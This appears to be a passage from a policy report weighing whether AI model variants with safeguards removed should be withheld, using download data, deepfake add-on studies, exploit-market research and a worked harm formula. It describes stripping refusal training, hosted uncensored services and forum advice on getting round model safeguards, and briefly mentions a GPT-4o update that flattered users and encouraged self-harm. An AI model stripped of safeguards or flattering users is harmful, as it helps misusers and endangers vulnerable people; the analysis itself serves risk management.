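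Broader definitions give larger numbers. Casper found about 7,000 models by searching for "uncensored" as well as "abliterated" (*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025). Lin and colleagues identified 11,598, but three quarters were compressed copies, which take up less memory and can run on an ordinary computer. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies published between January 2024 and March 2026. These figures are approximate because an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy.

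### Which models people download

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tracked 8,608 modified models on Hugging Face and counted 43.1 million downloads up to September 2025. By comparison, a single ordinary model from Alibaba had 38.4 million. Some of the 8,608 may not have had their safeguards removed, because the search terms included "roleplay".

Of about 1,300 accounts, the top five accounted for 60.6% of the downloads and the top 20 for 85.8%. Models from the top 20 accounts averaged roughly 8,000 downloads each, while models from other accounts averaged about 1,500. Part of this gap exists because accounts got into the top 20 by having many downloads, but it also fits with people preferring a source they have heard of.

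About 8% of the models in Lin and colleagues' study, or roughly 900, had more than 10,000 downloads each. This is a better guide than the average of 15,461 downloads per model, which is misleading because ten models account for nearly half of all the downloads. Most of those ten are ordinary models that had little or no refusal training for anyone to remove.

### Avoiding even small steps

Many users also leave the compression to someone else, although free software automates most of it. 10a Labs found 2.4 compressed copies for every original stripped model. The account that published the most copies takes requests from the public, and its request pages have about 3,000 discussions. Some requesters may have lacked the disk space or hardware to compress a large model, and others probably found it easier to ask.

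10a Labs also looked for public software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used stripped models. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This rise began before November 2025, when the release of an automated removal tool raised the number of new stripped models from about 89 a month to 338. The growth in projects coincided instead with the growth of Ollama, which lets users install a model with one command. Of the 1,643 projects, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

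The timing suggests that people use stripped models more when the models are easier to run, and that the number of models available matters less. This is not proof, because the models also improved in 2025. Sokhansanj's figures suggest the opposite, since compressed versions made up almost half of the models but only about a tenth of the downloads. The two findings may be compatible, because Sokhansanj did not count downloads from Ollama, and a rented machine may download the same full-size model again every time it starts.

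Lin and colleagues provide more direct evidence about people who could have made their own variant. They identified 52 web services running on uncensored open models, mostly for erotic role-play, unrestricted chat or hacking. Anyone who can build and run such a service can probably also fine-tune a small model or pay someone to do it. A few of the services trained their own models, but most used models that other people had published. Nearly half used a model whose licence prohibited commercial use, so their operators broke a licence rather than make a replacement.

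Criminals seem to behave similarly. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. In some, experienced users explained how to set up a private alternative to paid criminal chatbots and recommended starting from models that were already available. That was before automated tools made it so easy to remove safeguards. WXXI News describes a more recent exchange on a cybercrime forum, in which one user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls and another recommended one of those tools. As variants become easier to make, more misusers may make their own.

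### Stripped models as a service

For the largest models, hardware is a bigger obstacle than removing the safeguards, and hosted services spare users both. Around the end of August 2026, soon after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration launched a version with many of the safeguards removed. Gizmodo describes it as the company's latest model, so it was not the first. Customers use it through a web browser or an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. 10a Labs describes another company that was already selling hosted access to smaller models with their safeguards removed, in one case for $0.20 per million input tokens.

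Abliteration says the service lets defenders reproduce what an attacker would do. Some security firms told reporters they find such tools valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. So at least some of the demand comes from people who could make their own variant.

A customer of a hosted service doesn't need a checkpoint, a recipe or a rented machine. The provider can see requests and close accounts, but this makes the service safer than a public download only if the provider uses that control. SC Media reports that Abliteration was working on ways to prevent violent uses but did not yet have robust identity checks.

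### Deepfake add-ons

Image models provide the clearest evidence on whether people use ready-made variants when doing so saves them little work, because variants of these models are so easy to make. An add-on is a small file of extra weights that adapts an image model to a particular subject, such as one person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that making an add-on can take as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

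A search of Civitai, a site for sharing image models, found 34,439 models, most of them add-ons, that generate pictures of real people. They were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded them. The average was 433 downloads per model and about 5,300 per uploader.

Not all of these models were for sexual images. About 15% had the tag "sexy" and far fewer had an explicit one, but uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled a separate set of models by hand and found about 2,000 that depicted real people, 96% of them women. They found no sign that any of these people had consented.

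The downloads show that ready-made add-ons are popular even when making one is cheap, but they don't show that every user could have made one. A graphics card with 24 GB of memory is expensive, and some people who could run an add-on may have had to rent a machine to train it.

The study also could not count add-ons that people made and kept to themselves, and these could be common. The 100 most popular models accounted for nearly a tenth of all downloads, and almost all of them depicted famous women. Someone who wants fake images of a classmate is unlikely to find a ready-made file and would have to make one or use another kind of tool.

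Two investigations from 2026 suggest demand has continued. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* identified one user who offered more than a dozen files for making fake nudes of political figures, including sitting members of Congress. In 2025, Transformer and another outlet, 404 Media, had found hundreds of similar files targeting female celebrities. Hugging Face removed some of those, but Transformer found many others still on the site a year later.

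The non-profit AI Forensics tested browser-based image-editing tools, which require only one photograph and no add-on. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, seven of the nine most popular editing tools on Hugging Face undressed an AI-generated woman on request. The researchers then published a decoy tool that collected requests but produced no images. It received 1,081 submissions within a week, and 73% were sexual, although its description did not advertise that use.

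The decoy gives better evidence of misuse than a download count because it recorded what people asked for. The submissions could have come from far fewer people, and one week of data from one tool may not be typical. Still, people sent about 790 sexual requests to an unknown tool that had never produced a picture, which suggests that many people will try whatever is easiest to find.

### Published exploit code

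Computer security has a longer record of the same problem. A skilled attacker can write an exploit from the public description of a flaw, but can sometimes use one that researchers have published or buy one from criminals. If small savings in effort matter, attacks on a publicly known flaw should increase once a ready-made exploit is available.

*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) examined a Russian criminal market for exploits. In its sample of flaws traded there, attackers had exploited 93% of the critical ones and 62% of the less serious ones. Exploits that the market's members discussed more were also more likely to be used. The rate is far lower for flaws in general. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) covers 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018 and records real attacks on 921 of them, or 3.7%.

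The sale of an exploit may explain only part of this huge difference. Sellers choose flaws that criminals already want to attack, such as those in widely used software, and attackers might have exploited many of the same flaws without the market. The two studies also cover different periods and draw on different records. The market does show that criminals will pay for exploits, which some of them could presumably have written.

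A before-and-after comparison would deal with part of this problem. The nearest one is a study by Bilge and Dumitras, summarised in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026). They used records from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had been using for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

But in that study the flaw itself became public, and finding an unknown flaw takes far more work than writing an exploit for a known one. The result therefore shows what happens when publication saves attackers a great deal of work. All 18 flaws were also ones that somebody had already found worth attacking. The effect of publishing exploit code is also hard to separate from the effect of disclosing the flaw, because the two often happen close together. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites another study of 75,807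 flaws, in which 3,164 had public exploit code and the median delay before the code appeared was two days.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes public exploit code and real attacks as only loosely linked, because many published exploits go unused and many attackers rely on unpublished code.

None of these studies isolates the effect of publishing code for a flaw that is already known. To isolate it, researchers would have to track attacks on such flaws before and after the code appears, and compare them with attacks on similar flaws for which nobody publishes code. They would also have to check for cases where a wave of attacks led someone to publish the code, which would make the code look like the cause.

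### Would users just take another copy?

Download counts can overstate or understate harm. Many users are harmless, such as the security researchers and police who, according to WXXI News, use models without safeguards to simulate attacks. 10a Labs classified 25% of the GitHub projects it found as explicitly malicious, while Lin and colleagues, who had two people review a smaller set, classified only 14 of 229 (6%) that way. But one download can serve many people. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic chat service with more than 14,000 active users that ran two uncensored models from Hugging Face under new names.

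Even a perfect count of harmful users would not show how many a restriction would stop. Suppose 1,000 people a month download a stripped model to misuse it, and its makers withdraw it. If 900 switch to another copy, 70 make their own and 30 give up, monthly downloads of that model fall by 1,000, but the number of misusers falls by only 30.

People can easily substitute one variant for another when there are many similar copies. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other platforms. Substitution should be harder when the variant does something specific. An add-on that depicts one actress is useless to someone who wants pictures of another, though a general editing tool may work for both.

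Researchers could learn a lot from removals that have already happened. One account disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs finished collecting its data. The account had published 936 compressed copies of stripped models, 11% of all the copies 10a Labs counted. If downloads of the closest equivalents rose by about as much as that account had been getting, most of its users switched. If total downloads fell, some users may have given up, but others may have gone to Ollama or used an automated tool to strip models themselves, so researchers would need figures for those too.

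Deepfake add-ons would allow a better test, because the harm is partly visible. Suppose a platform removed every add-on for some celebrities and left those for others until later. Researchers could compare how many new fake images of each group appeared in the following months, excluding reposts. If the numbers fell only for the first group, the removal probably reduced the harm rather than just moving it elsewhere. Running a decoy tool before and after the removal would show whether people who had lost an add-on turned to editing tools instead.

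Police records could cover people who never appear in public data. An offender's seized computer may show whether the offender downloaded a variant or made it, and whether they had first tried and failed to make one. Offenders who get caught are not typical, but failed attempts would be the most direct evidence that ready-made copies give people variants they could not easily make themselves.

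## How much harm would a restriction prevent?

A restriction prevents harm only when it keeps a variant from people who would misuse it and would not get an equivalent some other way. There may be many such people if nobody else can match the variant for several months, but very few after the first week if it is a stripped copy of a popular open model.

People on both sides of the dispute can put their views into the same formula. For each group of potential misusers:

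harm prevented = group size × (share who have the variant if released − share who have it if withheld) × extra harm per user

Adding up the groups gives the total. "Having the variant" includes having an equivalent, whether the person made it or downloaded it. The extra harm per user is the harm a user does with the variant beyond what they would do with the next best tool.

People who think withholding achieves little are claiming that the two shares are nearly equal, while those who think a finished checkpoint itself provides uplift are claiming that the shares differ greatly, at least in some groups.

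### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 10,000 novices and 500 skilled people would like to misuse a variant. If its makers release it, 2% of the novices and 30% of the skilled people get it, while the rest lack the hardware, lose interest or never hear of it. If the makers withhold it, 0.1% of the novices and 25% of the skilled people still get an equivalent.

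If someone else has already published an equivalent, the withheld shares rise to 1.9% and 29.5%, because nearly everyone who wanted the makers' copy can use the other one.

| Situation and group | Users if released | Users if withheld | Users added by release | Harm added if all users are equally harmful | Harm added if skilled users are 20 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public equivalent, novices | 200 | 10 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
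| No public equivalent, skilled people | 150 | 125 | 25 | 25 | 500 |
| Public equivalent, novices | 200 | 190 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Public equivalent, skilled people | 150 | 147.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50 |

The unit of harm is the extra harm that one novice does with the variant. If all users are equally harmful and there is no public equivalent, withholding the variant prevents 215 units of harm, 88% of it from novices. If skilled users are 20 times as harmful as novices, withholding prevents 690 units, 72% of it from skilled users. Skilled users account for most of the prevented harm once each does more than 7.6 times as much extra harm as a novice.

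The restriction stops 215 of 350 users, or 61%. But if skilled users are 20 times as harmful as unskilled users, it prevents only 690 of 3,200 units of harm, or 22%, because most skilled users get an equivalent variant anyway.

A public equivalent reduces the benefit by more than 90% on either assumption about harm. It also makes the size of the benefit almost impossible to measure, although an estimate can still show that it is small. If skilled users are 20 times as harmful, an error of one percentage point in either group's withheld share changes the result by 100 units, more than the whole estimate of 60.

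### Who belongs in which group

The novices in the example correspond to Tse and colleagues' ordinary users, who rely on tools that others have published. The "skilled people" combine their other three types: skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. A real estimate should treat these three separately. For a stripped variant of a large model, the released and withheld shares should be nearly equal among professional teams, because a few thousand dollars of computing is a small obstacle to them. For something like OpenAI's biology variant, the shares might be nearly equal only among well-resourced actors.

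The groups also affect each other. In the example, a single upload by a skilled person could raise the novices' withheld share from 0.1% to 1.9%.

The harm a restriction would prevent also depends on the model's size. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the risk from the largest open models, which few other people can run or modify. If only 0.2% of the novices could run the variant, releasing it would add at most 20 novice users, and skilled people would cause nearly all the preventable harm.

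Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, divides potential misusers more finely. It rates them on six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels, and a profile is a combination of levels. For instance, a small extremist cell might have little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and patience.

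Technical skill is the main obstacle to re-deriving a stripped GLM-5.3, because the money and time required are low on Zhang's scales. A practised team would need $1,200 and three days, which fall in the second-lowest levels for funding ($1,000 to $50,000) and time. Anthropic's first attempt was slower, but it reached only the third level for time.

Zhang places people who edit weights directly at the fourth of five levels of technical sophistication. That seems about right for GLM-5.3 but too high for small models, because automated tools can remove their safeguards.

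The taxonomy is useful mainly because it separates technical sophistication, which largely determines whether someone can make the variant, from knowledge of the dangerous field, which affects what they can do with it. The two-group example leaves out people who have that knowledge but can't fine-tune a model, such as a biologist with no background in AI.

Suppose there are 200 such people, of whom 10% would have the variant if it is released and 1% if it is withheld. Release then adds 18 users. If each does 20 times as much extra harm as a novice, withholding the variant prevents another 360 units, nearly twice as much as it prevents among all 10,000 novices. A team deciding whether to publish a biology variant should probably worry about this group more than either of the others.

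But a factor of 20 may be wrong for experts. Zhang points out that someone with deep expertise needs only marginal help from an AI system to carry out complex operations. Suppose an expert would do 100 units of harm without the variant and 105 with it, while a novice would do none without it and 10 with it. The expert is far more dangerous, but the variant adds twice as much harm when the novice uses it. The formula should count only the added harm, which may be largest for people with intermediate skill, who can use the variant's answers and still need them.

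Disagreements about which adversaries to consider can be hard to see in published results. Zhang warns that two laboratories may seem to measure the same risk while assuming different adversaries, so each measures "a delta against a different zero". If one laboratory assumes the adversaries are biologists and another assumes they are novices, their estimates of marginal risk can differ even if they agree about the model.

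The formula can also include defenders, whose use of the variant reduces harm. If release would help them enough, the total could be negative, meaning that withholding the variant does more harm than it prevents. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers in hacking, at least in the short term. That makes a negative total less likely, but polling is weak evidence about any particular variant.

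### How long until an equivalent appears

A restriction prevents harm only until an equivalent model appears. For a stripped version of a popular open model, that takes days, as it did for GLM-5.3.

In the version of the example where skilled users are 20 times as harmful, withholding prevents harm at a rate of 690 units a year until an equivalent appears and 60 units a year after that. If the harm builds up evenly over a year and the equivalent appears after four days, withholding prevents about 67 units that year, only slightly more than the 60 it would prevent if the equivalent had existed from the start.

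Withholding prevents far more harm when the variant comes from a closed model. Until an open model of similar ability comes out, the withheld shares stay near zero and withholding prevents harm at the full rate of 3,200 units a year. If an open match takes five months and somebody strips its safeguards immediately, withholding prevents about 1,370 units in the first year, 20 times as much as for the popular open model.

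The delay for a variant of a closed model therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that since January 2026 the best open models have lagged by an average of four months on its general index of ability. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag varies a lot around the average, though. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different general index and measured each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Several leading open models were two to six months behind when their weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on November 4, 2026, matched a closed Claude model released 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, published on December 1, was 175 days behind.

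By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The 64-day figure is the better guide to how long a restriction lasts, since it measures the time from the closed model's release to the release of an open model that matched it. Even 64 days may be too short, because, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A laboratory deciding whether to release a variant of such a private model would already have had the model since that earlier date.

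For a hacking variant, lags in hacking ability matter more, and two estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, compares the model with closed ones on a hacking index. NIST estimated a lag of around four months, according to The Straits Times. Fasano and colleagues analyzed GLM-5.3 five months after Mythos Preview, a gap that falls between the two estimates.

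Open models' lag behind the frontier in hacking seems to have shortened since 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. AISI later put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind.

GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks, which agrees with CAISI's assessment of the same model. It was almost seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Still, an attacker who only needs help with short tasks may get a good substitute months before an attacker who wants the model to run a whole attack.

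These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a lag of four months on a public benchmark could be closer to eight. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can make those models look worse than they are. AISI thinks its own tests also slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

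Open models' lag also differs between fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test on photographs of furniture assembly in which open models trailed by about seven months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results, so a laboratory with a biology variant would need a comparison in biology.

None of these lags applies directly to a capability-elicited variant of an open model. Others already have the starting model, so they don't have to wait for a new one, but they may need months to collect data and train it. A better open model may also be released before they finish and make the variant obsolete. OpenAI's biology variant had close substitutes from the start, at least for the skills OpenAI tested.

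### What defenders do with the delay

Defenders can use a delay to reduce harm after it ends, a benefit not included in the example so far. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare.

In the example with a closed starting model, misusers would do about 3,140 units of harm a year once an equivalent was public. If defenders used the five months to cut that harm by a fifth, they would prevent about another 370 units in the rest of the first year, and more in later years. Defenders could do little of this in four days.

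A delay probably helps defenders more against hacking than against biological misuse. Defenders can fix a software flaw and send the repair to millions of computers. The biological defences that Tse and colleagues suggest include requiring companies that sell DNA to check orders, which would take new rules as well as technical work. A delay of several months might therefore make little difference to what a misuser could do in biology, unless governments were already preparing such rules.

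### The variant may not help much

Withholding a variant can't prevent more harm than the variant would have added compared with having no AI at all (its absolute uplift), even if the released and withheld shares are far apart. For example, if a biology variant doesn't help novices complete dangerous work, keeping it from 10,000 of them prevents no harm.

The best evidence on novices is a randomised laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus from genetic material. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with language models (about four people) and 6.6% of those without (about five).

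The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a lower chance of success) to 2.62 times. So few people completed the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

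Suppose, again for illustration, that a novice has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous procedure with the internet alone and a 7% chance with the variant. Keeping the variant from the 190 novices whom withholding stops in the example would then prevent about four completed procedures if they had only the internet to fall back on. If they could also use an existing open model that raises their chance to 6.5%, withholding the variant would prevent only about one.

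The trial tested mid-2025 models, and newer models are much more capable. No similar trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the cap could now be considerably higher. But the participants had a laboratory, which many novices who wanted to cause harm would lack. Zhang considers access to restricted facilities, such as university laboratories, the most significant step in getting the infrastructure for misuse.

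The result doesn't apply to hacking, where the model can do much of the work itself and the user needs only a computer. The cap is probably higher there, but tests on simulated networks can overstate it. AISI acknowledges, for example, that its networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### The inputs nobody has measured

Nobody has measured how many people would misuse a given variant, and surveys are unlikely to show it. The two shares are almost as uncertain, since download counts don't show what people would have done without that copy. Extra harm per user is even harder to estimate, because it requires comparing what a misuser did with what they would have done using the next best tool. The delay before an equivalent appears is easier to measure, because hosting sites record when people upload models. But an upload date doesn't show whether the copy works,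 and nobody seems to have systematically tested how long a good one takes to appear.

Some conclusions need only a few of these inputs. Within a single group whose members would all do about the same extra harm, the fraction of the variant's harm that withholding prevents is:

(released share − withheld share) ÷ released share

The group's size and the harm per user cancel out when calculating the fraction of a group's harm that withholding prevents. In the example, withholding prevents 95% of the harm from novices if there is no public equivalent and 5% if there is one. For skilled people, the figures are about 17% and 2%, respectively. If nearly everyone in a group would get an equivalent anyway, withholding prevents only a small fraction of that group's harm, regardless of how large or dangerous the group is. But a small fraction of a very large harm can still matter, and estimating the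 fraction prevented across all groups still requires a guess about their relative sizes and danger.

A laboratory could also estimate part of the withheld share with an experiment. Zhang wants evaluators to specify their assumptions about adversaries before they run a test, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Following this advice, a laboratory could recruit 20 engineers who have never stripped a model, give each $5,000 and two weeks to work under supervision, and count how many produce a working equivalent.

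If only two of the 20 people managed to make the variant, then probably few misusers with similar skills and resources could make it themselves, although they might still download someone else's. If 18 succeeded, the laboratory would know that such people could make it, but not how many would try. Twenty people is a small sample, but the result would still be better evidence than a guess by the variant's makers, who already know how to make it.

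## Which level of access should a re-derivable variant have?

The right level of access for a variant depends mainly on how hard it is to re-derive and how much harm someone could do with it. If a variant is easy to re-derive, that is a reason to loosen access, because withholding it stops few people. That reason weakens as the possible harm grows, since a team can't take back a published variant if publishing it was a mistake.

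### Five access tiers

Makers can let outsiders use a variant without giving them a copy, either by answering their requests over the internet or by letting them work on the makers' own machines. These two kinds of controlled access suit different research, so it helps to treat them as separate tiers, for a total of five.

| Tier | What a user can do | What the holder can see | What the holder can take back |
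|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | Run, modify and share the variant | The number of downloads | Nothing |
| Approved download | The same, unless an agreement forbids sharing | Who received a copy | Future downloads only |
| Hosted queries | Send requests and read the answers | Every request and answer | The user's account |
| Supervised use on the holder's machines | Run experiments on the weights, including further training | Every experiment, and every file before it leaves | All access |
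| Makers only | Nothing | The team's own use | No outsider has access |

The developer loses control of copies only in the two download tiers, because the weights end up on somebody else's disk. In the other three tiers, a copy gets out only if someone steals or leaks it.

An approved download can come with an agreement not to share the file, but such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking the variant within a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200, so an approved download for 200 people will probably become a public one.

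Requiring approval also does little to restrict access unless somebody checks the applicants. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose files users can get only after accepting conditions. If clicking "accept" is enough, the files are still effectively public.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 shows how much control a developer keeps when it hosts a model itself. Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, describe it as a version of Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards removed, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. It is therefore much like a stripped variant of a closed model. Anthropic switched it off in June 2026, which it could not have done if its customers had held the weights.

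Hosted queries are too limited for some safety research. A researcher who can only send requests can't examine a model's internal states or test whether further training breaks a defence. Supervised use allows both, and it lets the makers check results before researchers take them away. With a hosted model, users keep every answer they have received, even after the makers close their accounts.

### Re-derivation cost against severity

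The next table suggests a starting tier for each combination of cost and severity. Severity is the worst harm that a user could realistically do with the variant's help:

- Mild harm is a nuisance or a small loss, such as spam.
- Serious harm does lasting damage to people or organisations, as ransomware and fake sexual images of real people do.
- Severe harm means many deaths or the loss of essential services.

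A low re-derivation cost is up to about $5,000, with no need for expert data. A middle cost is up to about $50,000, and a high cost is anything above that. The cost also counts as high if re-derivation requires data that outsiders can't get.

| Re-derivation cost | Mild harm | Serious harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Public download | Approved download | Supervised use |
| Middle | Public download | Hosted queries | Supervised use |
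| High | Approved download, then public | Hosted queries | Makers only |

The boundaries are judgements, and a team could reasonably move a case by one tier. The table includes cost because it roughly indicates what share of misusers a restriction would stop. In the severe column, cost makes little difference unless it is so high that hardly anyone else could make the variant.

A stripped copy of Llama 2 belongs in the top left cell today, because newer open models give much more useful answers. Most models that researchers have trained to lie or misbehave for study belong there too, because they offer little that a criminal would want. The main danger is that somebody uses one without knowing what it is, and a clear label deals with that better than a restriction would.

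A stripped GLM-5.3 is cheap to make and could do serious harm, so it falls under approved download in the table. Restricting it could still help, even though modified versions appeared within days, because a professionally tested copy could be better than those. The team can loosen access once somebody has shown that the tested copy is no better.

### A cheap variant that could do severe harm

Suppose a team discovers that $1,200 of fine-tuning makes an open model much better at helping people produce a dangerous virus. Anyone determined could do the same, so withholding the variant might prevent only 2% of the harm that people would do with it. Even so, publishing it may not be justified.

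Even a 2% reduction in harm can justify restricting a variant if the total harm is large. Suppose misusers would do 10,000 units of harm a year with the virus variant and 100 with a spam-writing variant that is equally easy to re-derive. Withholding the virus variant would prevent 200 units of harm a year, while withholding the spam variant would prevent 2. If researchers would gain 50 units a year more from a public download of either variant than from supervised use, the team should restrict the virus variant and publish the spam variant.

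The team may also have underestimated how hard it would be for other people to re-derive the variant, because it knows that the method works and which settings to use, and perhaps nobody else does. It should therefore handle this knowledge as carefully as the weights. Since the starting model is already public, it is a bigger problem than one more variant of it, and the team should tell the model's developer and the people who could build defences before announcing anything.

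Once equally good copies of a re-derivable variant are online, restricting it to supervised use prevents very little. This is the best objection to the restriction, and it is a reason to loosen the tier when those copies appear, but it doesn't justify being the first to publish one.

### A costly variant that could do only mild harm

Few outsiders could have repeated the training behind OpenAI's hacking variant of gpt-oss, but the variant was hardly better than the original model. Restricting access to it would therefore have prevented little harm, even though the cost of re-deriving it would, taken alone, place it in one of the strictest tiers. A high cost only means that a restriction would work well, not that there is much harm to prevent.

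There are still two reasons to begin with an approved download. Tests may miss abilities that better tools would bring out, and another team could train the checkpoint further. The makers could give a few dozen outside researchers several months to look for problems, then publish the variant if the researchers find none.

OpenAI withheld both the hacking and biology variants. The table would also support withholding the biology variant if its worst realistic use is severe, but would support more access to the hacking variant.

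### A restriction can be lifted later

A team that restricts a variant can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

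Copies spread quickly even when a model is hard to run. Nine days after GLM-5.3's weights became public, Z.ai's model card showed about 410,000 downloads and listed 37 compressed versions. There were probably far fewer users than downloads, but nobody could have found and deleted all their copies.

A simple calculation shows how much this asymmetry can matter. Suppose publishing a variant would give researchers 10 units of benefit, with a probability *p* of also doing 100 units of harm. The expected net benefit of publishing now is 10 − 100*p*. If the team first spends three months finding out whether the variant is harmful, and publishes only if it isn't, the delay reduces the benefit from 10 units to 8, so the expected net benefit is 8(1 − *p*). Waiting is better whenever *p* is above about 2%.

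Waiting has this advantage only if the team learns something in the meantime. If it runs no tests and sets no date to revisit the decision, it loses the 2 units and learns nothing. A restriction can cause permanent losses too, because a researcher who couldn't get the variant in time may drop the study.

Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can deal with the risks, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish. That seems right for variants that could do serious or severe harm. For variants that could do only mild harm, it would delay publication a lot while preventing very little harm.

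### Different tiers for weights, data, recipe and results

The makers of a variant can set a different access tier for each part of their work. For a biology variant that could do severe harm, they might allow supervised use of the weights but withhold the training data, since a skilled team could reuse the data on the next open model. They could publish an outline of the recipe and show the code only to approved researchers. They could also publish overall test scores but show the model's full answers only to reviewers, because some answers might be dangerous.

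Research groups differ in what they release. *Deep Ignorance* published its models but not the documents its filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues, who faced a similar question with protein models, withheld both models and data. Both choices are defensible, but outsiders can test the *Deep Ignorance* defence by attacking the models, while readers of the protein study have to take more on trust.

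Makers need to consider the tiers together, because restricting the weights gives no more protection than the cost of rebuilding them from everything else that is public. If the data and code are public and training takes $500 of computing, keeping the weights on a guarded machine denies an outsider only that $500 of computing and whatever the makers' testing was worth. It therefore makes sense to set the tiers for the data and the recipe first, since each further disclosure makes the remaining restrictions less effective.

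### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages over two weeks in August 2026, first to selected security partners, then more widely through an API, and on August 28 as public weights. The company staged the release because the model had become better at hacking than it had expected. According to KIberblick, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

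Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He saw the delay as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. Wagner isn't neutral, because Concordia AI co-wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai.

The delay could do little to make the downloaded model safer. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai's safeguards included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that the company planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Those controls work on Z.ai's servers, not on a downloaded copy. Axios reported that the company acknowledged on the day of the announcement that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

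Defenders did get two weeks' notice. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* reports that Z.ai claims to have found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, or about nine per project. Two weeks is not long for volunteers to fix nine flaws and get the fixes to all their users.

The delay also didn't cover the whole family of models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which appeared while Z.ai was still withholding the full model's weights, reports that the company had already published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash under a permissive licence. Anthropic later found that Flash could also build working exploits. The article contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of hacking.

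The full model's licence contains one lasting control. IlSoftware.it reports that companies with revenue above a certain level must pass a security review by Z.ai if they sell access to GLM-5.3. The requirement may influence large hosting companies, but smaller ones are exempt and an anonymous uploader can ignore it.

A partner who made a stripped copy before August 28 should have kept it within the controlled environment, because outsiders could not re-derive it until then.

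### Hugging Face's removal of one variant

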